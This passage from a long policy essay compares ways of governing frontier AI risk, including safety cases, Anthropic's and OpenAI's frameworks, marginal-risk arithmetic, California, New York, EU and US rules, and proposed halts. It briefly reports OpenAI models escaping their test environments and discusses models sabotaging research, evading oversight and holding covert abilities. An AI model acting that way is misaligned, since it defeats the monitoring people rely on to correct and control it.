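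OpenAI's dissenting report is a small, internal version of a risk case, and it improves on a review by people who have read only one side. It gives someone the job of finding flaws, and the training team has to respond. A dissenter would probably have asked Heron's maker about shared passwords. The reviewers also get a second estimate of the risk, and they know not to trust either estimate very much if the two are far apart.

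The main weakness is that the dissenter works for the same company, has much the same information and may share the authors' assumptions. Disagreement inside OpenAI has not always had much effect. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives by email months before the company's models escaped their test environments. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Under the new guidelines, a warning in a dissenting report would at least reach three people, any of whom could stop the run.

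An employee also has to feel safe enough to write a harsh report. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had not dismissed the three researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out, and said they had broken rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI's account is right, a dissenter who believes the letter may tone down their report.

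The report therefore deals fairly well with one-sided evidence, as long as a colleague can see the problem and dares to describe it. It does much less about the complaint from safety engineering, because the dissenter starts work once the safety case is complete, when the team has already made most of its choices about data and design. Bringing in the dissenter at the design stage would help, as would giving the job to an outsider. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators pay for as much expert work on the risk case as goes into the safety case.

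### When nobody can make the case

Westover (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A supporter of safety cases could agree and say that the developer should then stop, because it bears the burden of proof.

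Westover doubts it would stop, because the arguments will be complicated, there is no agreed way of judging them, and the pressure to continue will be intense. He expects auditors to let weak cases through, so that companies carry on as dangerously as before but with the auditors' approval. Auditors could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety. He would rather have the law slow AI research now, while people develop a science of risk assessment.

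Any plan that can require a company to stop needs someone willing to enforce it. OpenAI's handling of its Critical threshold shows that this applies to capability thresholds too, but safety cases are more vulnerable to weak enforcement. A company can't easily dispute a test score when it has published a limit for it, while readers may miss a weak step in a two-hundred-page argument or see it as a matter of opinion.

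Clymer and colleagues suggest turning as much of the review as possible into hard standards. For instance, a short, explicit safety argument can support a rule that developers must secure the weights of any model able to survive by itself on the internet. Feakins and colleagues object that rigid rules defeat the purpose of a safety case, which should adapt to each system. That is a good reason not to standardise the whole argument, but a developer can still say in advance what would make it fail. Heron's maker could announce that it will withdraw its case if hired testers obtain accounts in more than 1 in 20 attempts, a rate at which the risk is still well below its limit. OpenAI's automatic pause already works this way. The company sets the deadline for alerts beforehand, so the run can stop without anyone having to argue for it.

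## Fourth view: published risk reports and judgement relative to competitors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is based on the argument that the level of risk depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

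It concluded that a developer should promise only what it can deliver alone, recommend further measures for the whole industry, and report candidly on the risk it imposes. It gave up its 2023 promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short.

### Why promise less?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive gives a more hopeful reason for staying in the race (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and others copy it. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few of these conversations. He thinks the method works best for the leading company, but accepts that leading also speeds up the field. His evidence is mostly his own experience.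 Eleven other companies published frameworks after Anthropic did, but governments had also asked them to.

Williams and Freund, two GovAI researchers, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the company would then have had to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. If a report can't stop anything by itself, its writers can be franker. They still face some pressure, since a frank report could put off customers or attract regulators. Karnofsky, who had made the case for if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite of the policy.

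### Company plans and industry recommendations

The policy sets out Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for all developers in another. In shortened form, Anthropic lists these for its four threat models:

| Threat | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its present filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
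| New chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection and response | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security that can stop theft by states |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities, inclinations and monitoring in its risk reports | A strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
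| Automated research | Complete ambitious security projects, record and analyse all critical AI development, and test alignment and safeguards | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations for known weapons and misaligned systems. It makes no such prediction for the other two risks. A "strong argument" is close to a safety case, but Anthropic doesn't promise to produce such an argument before going ahead, except in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors.

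### A roadmap with dates

Anthropic sets more specific goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can revise without changing the policy. It calls them public goals that it will grade itself on, rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it. In the May version, Anthropic (2026) aimed to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, with AI searching them for signs of sabotage or theft. It also aimed to improve its security broadly by July 2027.

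Anthropic's early results are mixed. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. But it had postponed part of its long-range security research from May to September to free people for more urgent security work. It also finished a study of how long it should keep user data but decided not to set a follow-up goal. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and readers could compare the changes with the original goals. However, Anthropic both chose the goals and decided whether it had met them.

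The timing is a bigger problem. In May, Anthropic thought its models might automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had already met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. At the time of the filing, the target dates for some of its goals were still months away.

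### What a risk report contains

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. They cover all its public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described. If such an internal model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the greater risk.

Anthropic has to present its evidence about the models, describe the safeguards, assess the risk that remains, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also review what has happened since the last report, including safeguards that didn't work as described, roadmap goals it missed, and decisions to use risky models internally.

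In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, the section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the company's threat modelling is good enough. The section also discusses ways the assessment could be wrong and includes a review by Claude. This resembles a safety case, but a weak argument doesn't automatically stop training, use or deployment. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

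The reports have contained some embarrassing facts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the safeguards that Anthropic promises to maintain. This is decent evidence that the company will publish bad news. It also shows that a company may fail to keep a promise even when it doesn't need anyone's help to keep it.

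### Who approves a report, and who checks it

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can appoint members of Anthropic's board, and its own members have no financial stake in the company. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk when the industry's absolute risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

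This is a sensible check on a tempting argument, but it gives a company some incentive to conclude that its absolute risk is low, because reporting a low risk avoids both the extra disclosure and the extra approval.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and the public version omits so much that outsiders can't properly judge its conclusions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text and can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

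The November filing leaves the first condition unclear. Zinner notes that a day earlier, Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements can both be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about the company's rate of progress. But if no single model has crossed the threshold, the company can say it has met the threshold as a company without triggering a compulsory review.

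Anthropic has already had an external review, before reaching the trigger that requires one. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the review, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the removals affected the findings.

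Four revisions have left the basic design intact. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4, from July, as current. The revisions adjusted some thresholds, gave the Trust its powers over outside review, and required Anthropic to disclose every redaction. All staff with regular clearance used to see the complete report, but the revised policy only requires Anthropic to share it with 200 employees, and the rest get a version with a few redactions.

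### Three promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic makes stronger promises for three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument it recommends to others, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
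- **Its competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own work until it can.
- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

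The first two are real if-then commitments, but it is hard to tell whether their conditions are met. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. It admits that it will often have to use its judgement.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that the list leaves out the case he considers most likely, in which a strong competitor with worse safeguards is close behind. He presumes that Anthropic would then carry on, as long as it thought its safeguards were sufficiently better. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause even when none of the three promises applied, so it could stop in this case but has not promised to.

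### How small marginal risks hide a large total

The case he describes is also the one in which marginal risk matters most. Suppose, for example, that five developers offer equally capable models with equally good filters, and terrorists are equally likely to use any of them. Together the models create a 1 in 100 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. If one developer withdrew its model, 95% of the terrorists who would have used it would switch to another.

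| What is measured | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Total risk from all five models | 1 in 100 |
| Absolute risk from one model | 1 in 500 |
| Marginal risk from one model, which disappears if its developer alone withdraws it | 1/500 × 5%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| All five marginal risks added together | 1 in 2,000 |

Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 1 in 10,000 to the risk. If each applied a limit of 1 in 5,000 to its marginal risk, all five would pass, although the total risk is fifty times that limit. Adding up the marginal risks also understates the total, because the sum is only a twentieth of it. The rest of the risk would disappear only if several developers acted together.

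The same example supports Anthropic's argument. Suppose one developer improves its filters to stop nine-tenths of the attacks that now get through, and 95% of the terrorists it blocks go elsewhere. The total risk falls by less than 1 in 10,000. If all five developers make the same improvement, it falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The lone developer pays the full cost of its filters but achieves a hundredth of the reduction that all five could achieve together. That is a good reason for it to want a rule that applies to everyone, but little justification for calling its own product safe. A report that gave only the marginal figure would leave this out, so Anthropic's promise to acknowledge high absolute risk is important.

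This reasoning works less well for misalignment. A terrorist denied one company's model could use a rival's instead, but if a company's own model might sabotage its research, withdrawing the model removes nearly all of that risk. To justify continuing, the company has to argue that the world would be more dangerous if a less careful rival took the lead, which is much harder to quantify.

### Competitors in OpenAI's and Google's rules

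OpenAI's 2025 framework covers the case missing from Anthropic's list, in which another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that the release has happened and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

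Requiring an announcement is valuable because OpenAI couldn't then lower its standards quietly. The condition about overall risk is weaker. In the example above, once one of the five developers had removed its filters, any of the others could probably meet this condition. The other four could then weaken their safeguards in turn, each keeping them slightly better than the first company's. If the first company later repaired its filters, terrorists could still use the other four models.

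Google also considers rival models when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI attaches special conditions to this comparison and Anthropic requires higher approval for it, but Google does neither. In its February 2025 framework, Google went further and said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. None of the three companies sets a total level of risk above which it would stop regardless of what its competitors do.

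### The dispute over the rewrite

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In his view, the old safety levels were meant to make the company keep its commitments even when this became difficult, or admit that it had broken them. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one. A company can always convince itself if the decision matters enough to it. Considering marginal risk makes this easier, since the company can cite a rival's carelessness as well as its own precautions.

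He also objects that a risk report doesn't have to come before a release, and he fears that Anthropic will no longer keep itself ready to pause. He would require the board, the Trust, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve any substantial increase in capability, whether or not the company relies on marginal risk. But he accepts that a report is more likely to be honest and complete if it can't block anything.

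Anthropic's defenders can point out that the old promise to pause was never unconditional. Williams and Freund trace its escape clause to a 2023 footnote that allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was much broader and applied if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Williams and Freund also say that many people thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The critics therefore have a fair complaint about what Anthropic led people to believe, even if the text allowed it to change course.

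Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but later came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, because the second would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. This supports the rewrite less than it seems to, since Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead, although it now has to show its reasoning and get the board and the Trust to agree.

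They also note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards and that no other leading company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They worry most that Anthropic has become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed governments in a way that a report admitting to high risk will not. However, they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought it had given up less than others believed.

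Events in November 2026 count against that doubt. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up. Amodei presented Anthropic's latest precautions as voluntary steps taken alone. These precautions show that a company can still hold back without a binding promise, and that it doesn't always regard acting alone as futile. But outsiders could not have predicted from the policy when Anthropic would pause, and they can't tell from it when the pause should end.

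The previous month, Amodei had defended the rewrite against Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who listed it among the company's failings. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility, and that its sacrifices, such as very strict biological filters and support for a California safety law, showed it was serious. Those sacrifices are some reason to trust the present leadership, but they are less reassuring about what the company would do under different leaders or greater commercial pressure.

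Williams and Freund think that Anthropic could have promised more without falling behind, for example by guaranteeing a minimum budget for its roadmap goals. They add that if the basic problem is collective action, the company should push harder for regulation. Anthropic says the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Amodei's November essay proposes a law with compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. Mowshowitz thought an earlier Anthropic draft bill, which leaked, would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

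## Fifth view: limits set and checked from outside the company

Amodei's call for a law partly fits a fifth view, whose supporters think that a company that profits from an AI system should not decide how much risk other people bear. Their argument applies even to an honest company, because a company that misjudges the risk suffers only part of the resulting harm.

Suppose Heron creates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But Heron's maker is worth $50 billion and can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $5 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $50 million a year, but the company's expected loss by at most $2.5 million. A company that considered only its own finances would reject the safeguard, even if its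 risk report were perfectly accurate and the courts were certain to make it pay.

Company leaders also care about other things, and some have paid for safeguards that this calculation would rule out. But most of the people at risk did not choose those leaders and can't remove them. OpenAI accepts the point in principle. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), describes the current arrangement as "private governance" and wants democratically accountable standards to replace it.

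Supporters of outside limits differ over how much of the decision to take from the company. Some would let the company write its own plan but legally require it to publish and follow that plan. Others want a public authority that sets standards and can block a release. The strictest want to halt the most advanced development until someone shows that it is safe.

### What the rules require in late 2026

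Most American rules so far take the first approach or are voluntary, while Europe's go somewhat further.

| Rule | Before public release | Use inside the company | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A finding that each major risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and a report to the EU's AI Office | In principle, the same finding governs development and use | Where its risk tiers lie and which risks are acceptable |
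| California's SB 53, and New York's similar act from 2027 | A published safety plan, and a report on the model by the day of release | In California, the plan must cover it and the state receives summaries | Thresholds, safeguards and acceptable risk |
| US early access | Government access for up to 30 days, nominally voluntary | No published requirement | Formally, whether to take part |
| White House accord | No known condition for release | An internal safety team and an outside auditor | Whether to comply, since there are no penalties |

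California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in September 2025. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote that it filled a void left by Congress. Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and sooner if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

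The law makes the company's own promises binding. Heron's maker set its risk limit at 1 in 50,000 a year, so the state could take the company to court if it released Heron with a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the company had set its limit at 1 in 1,000, the same release would be lawful.

That looks like a serious weakness, but the law also has another purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. The companies have much of the technical knowledge, so they design the precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended this approach. Its best feature is that a legislature can act before anyone knows which safeguards are right. (One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined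 Anthropic, one of its advisers OpenAI, and another writer the California office that receives the incident reports.)

SB 53 also covers models that the public never sees. A company's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The company must send summaries of its assessments to the state, normally every three months. Officials can learn about a dangerous internal model from these summaries, but the law gives them no power to switch it off.

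OpenAI has read this duty narrowly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they will circumvent oversight. It seems not to cover an employee who used an internal model to plan an attack.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and made the act similar to California's law. The amended act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect in January 2027.

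### Europe's tiers, and how OpenAI filled them in

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply, or show it in another way. A signatory works through these steps for each risk:

1. Define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
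2. State which tiers are acceptable, and why.
3. Add a safety margin for weak elicitation, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail.
4. Go ahead with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable.

Signatories must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under the code, unlike SB 53, an unfavourable finding is a reason to stop. The European Commission does not approve models before release, but since August 2026 it has been able to restrict or withdraw a model and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

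OpenAI's legal framework shows how much the code leaves open. It sets three tiers for each risk except manipulation, which the company considers too new a subject. In biology, the upper two tiers copy the High and Critical levels from OpenAI's own earlier framework almost word for word. But the earlier framework is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, while the legal one counts harm as serious from just over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. If the levels were right for the earlier framework, one would expect the legal one to set them lower.

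The safety margin is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI's example of a margin is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule this out, which it already did before the code required a margin. The company says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it gives no figure for the largest acceptable risk.

The code does help, because OpenAI has to write down why it thinks a risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion, and a regulator that can impose fines can ask to see the reasoning. This could lead to real outside limits if the Commission starts rejecting tiers it finds too lax.

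### Washington in 2026

Much of what the US federal government does in this area is secret. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", an October article in *Lawfare*, describes these events and argues that the system amounts to licensing in practice.

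These cases show that a government can stop a release within days. But in early November, according to *The Information*, the administration was still refusing to disclose details of the framework. A developer can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen. Officials can also take the decision away from the company without being answerable for it, since the public can't tell whether they blocked a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

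The White House accord of 29 September is more open but weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by the end of that month. There is no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Reuters gives the deadline for the minimum standards as 31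 January, so a company may have to hire its auditor a month before anyone has settled what the auditor should check.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so it would gain from accreditation rules, but the question is fair. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

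### A public authority that can block a release

Disclosure does little to help if a company faithfully follows a bad plan. In medicine and aviation, officials must approve a new drug or aircraft before the company can sell it. Such a system also deals with the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its promises. A developer that builds expensive safeguards doesn't lose customers to a careless competitor if the competitor can't release its model.

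Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposed something in between. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the most capable models, and publish a review, in which it would state where it disagreed with the company.

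A government agency could then act in four situations:

- The developer has not published the required documents or had the required evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options and suggests ways to limit them, such as requiring the agency to go to court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk. It also suggests barring the agency from favouring or punishing a developer for reasons unrelated to danger. This last limit soon looked relevant, because the Commerce Department forced Anthropic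 to withdraw its models two days after the proposal came out.

If lawmakers adopted all these limits, evaluators would hold most of the power. An agency that thought a model was dangerous could do nothing about the danger itself until the company or an evaluator agreed. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases, which would help a good deal.

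The proposal is weaker on timing. Evaluators would review the company's latest risk report rather than approve each new model, so the public could be using a model for months before an outsider found that it was too risky. The agency could then cut off access to the model, but not to weights that had already been published or stolen.

OpenAI has asked for less. *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint* quotes the company's view that the role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's testing body, should be to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments". Lehane's September article calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The two positions are compatible, but they don't make clear what would happen if CAISI found a model too dangerous and the company disagreed.

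### A common line for every developer

In November, OpenAI returned to the subject of shared limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for both safety thresholds and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI calls the limits "evolving", so it is unclear whether any level would be permanently off limits. To apply either kind of limit, developers would need a way to compare their models.

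OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

**log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>]**

Here N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be ln 2, or about 0.69. A better model has a lower log-perplexity.

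*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This is an if-then commitment for a whole industry, and it could require developers to stop before anyone had identified a particular danger.

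Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, so that the logarithms add up to −980 for both. A model that divides the passage into 1,400 tokens scores 0.70, while one that divides it into 2,000 scores 0.49 and appears to be far past the limit. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are. Developers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and using the same secret test passages.

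A harder problem is that the measure applies to the base model, before later training teaches it to use tools and work through long tasks. Two products built on the same base model could differ greatly in what they can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems right. He also thanks OpenAI for publishing its own scores, which let competitors see where it stands.

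The forum post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes a limit tied more closely to what models can do. Development would halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, meaning that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. An independent body would decide when this had happened. The post criticises OpenAI's Critical level for AI research as too permissive, impossible to measure, and designed with a way out for the company. The two-month limit is definite, but testers would need many tasks of that length to measure it, and someone would have to justify choosing two months rather than one or six.

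### The case for a halt

People who want a halt doubt that an authority with the power to block releases could use it sensibly. If nobody knows how to show that a system far more capable than people is safe, as Westover argues, an honest regulator would have to reject every application, and one under pressure would approve weak ones. Supporters of a halt think it would be simpler to forbid work on such systems until the science exists. A ban would delay some of the benefits of AI, but a mistake with such a system might be permanent.

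A general halt would also remove the most common excuse for carrying on, that a more careless rival would otherwise take the lead.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The second condition is about legitimacy, since the public could refuse to take the risk even if every expert thought it was small.

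In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected in November, in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI", that the bill covers systems already in use. If so, it would do much more than stop the development of more powerful systems, and supporters of a halt would do better to limit the ban to systems more advanced than existing products.

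Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress. OpenAI partly agrees. Lehane writes that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". But he also says AI is already speeding up parts of research, and OpenAI wants to build automated researchers that work under human supervision. Lawmakers writing a ban would therefore have to define how much supervision is enough.

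*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a conditional pause. Developers of models above a certain size would face audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. This avoids stopping work that turns out to be safe, but it again depends on auditors being able to tell which work is safe.

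### Slow laws, inexpert officials, big firms and foreign rivals

New York's act will take effect about eighteen months after the legislature passed it, and AI moves faster than that. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met the goal it set the previous autumn of building an "automated research intern", and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. The Carnegie report argues that a law can require evidence now and leave detailed limits until later, though it accepts that California will also have to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. This approach suits disclosure laws best, because a duty to publish test results stays useful when the tests change. A limit written into a statute could be out of date before it took effect, so Anthropic proposes that an agency review which developers the rules cover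 at least once a year.

The Carnegie report says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models, and it doesn't deny that governments lack expertise. But checking a company's argument takes less knowledge than building the model, and a government can employ its own testers, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. Anthropic suggests pooling money for evaluators so that none depends on a single developer. OpenAI has supported two California bills that would help, one to designate qualified assessors and another to register AI auditors. But Anthropic says a mature field of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet, and a power to block releases would be risky without one.

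Critics also suspect that the largest companies want regulation because it would burden their smaller competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's proposal would provoke this accusation. Anthropic and OpenAI reply that the rules should cover only the few companies with the most capable systems. That protects most start-ups, but companies just above the threshold would still be at a disadvantage. Testing that costs $10 million a year would take 2% of the income of a company earning $500 million and 0.1% of the income of one earning $10 billion. An exemption based on income would also cover a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

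Developers abroad are the hardest problem. A state or country can set conditions for companies that sell to its residents, wherever those companies are. But it can't easily control how a foreign laboratory uses a model internally, or stop people from downloading weights published elsewhere. The Carnegie report points out that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's, and that many governments face the same questions. Laws may spread as governments copy each other, though this is more likely among governments that already agree.

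The companies want an international system too. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported in June that OpenAI wanted an organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and rules for reporting incidents, with the United States taking the lead. Governments could agree on these without agreeing to halt development. California's reports would be useful even if no other government required them, but a halt in one country might move the most advanced work to another.

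## Can tests show that a dangerous capability is absent?

Companies that rely on thresholds, risk limits or a safety case need to know what a model can do, and so do regulators that can block a release. If a model breaks into a well-protected system during a test, it has that ability, but a failed attempt could have causes other than a lack of ability.

### Why a failed test proves little

One cause is chance. Suppose Heron can break into a certain kind of server once in every hundred attempts, and its testers let it try 100 times. There is a 37% chance that every attempt fails and the testers report that Heron can't break in. A criminal who lets it try 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed.

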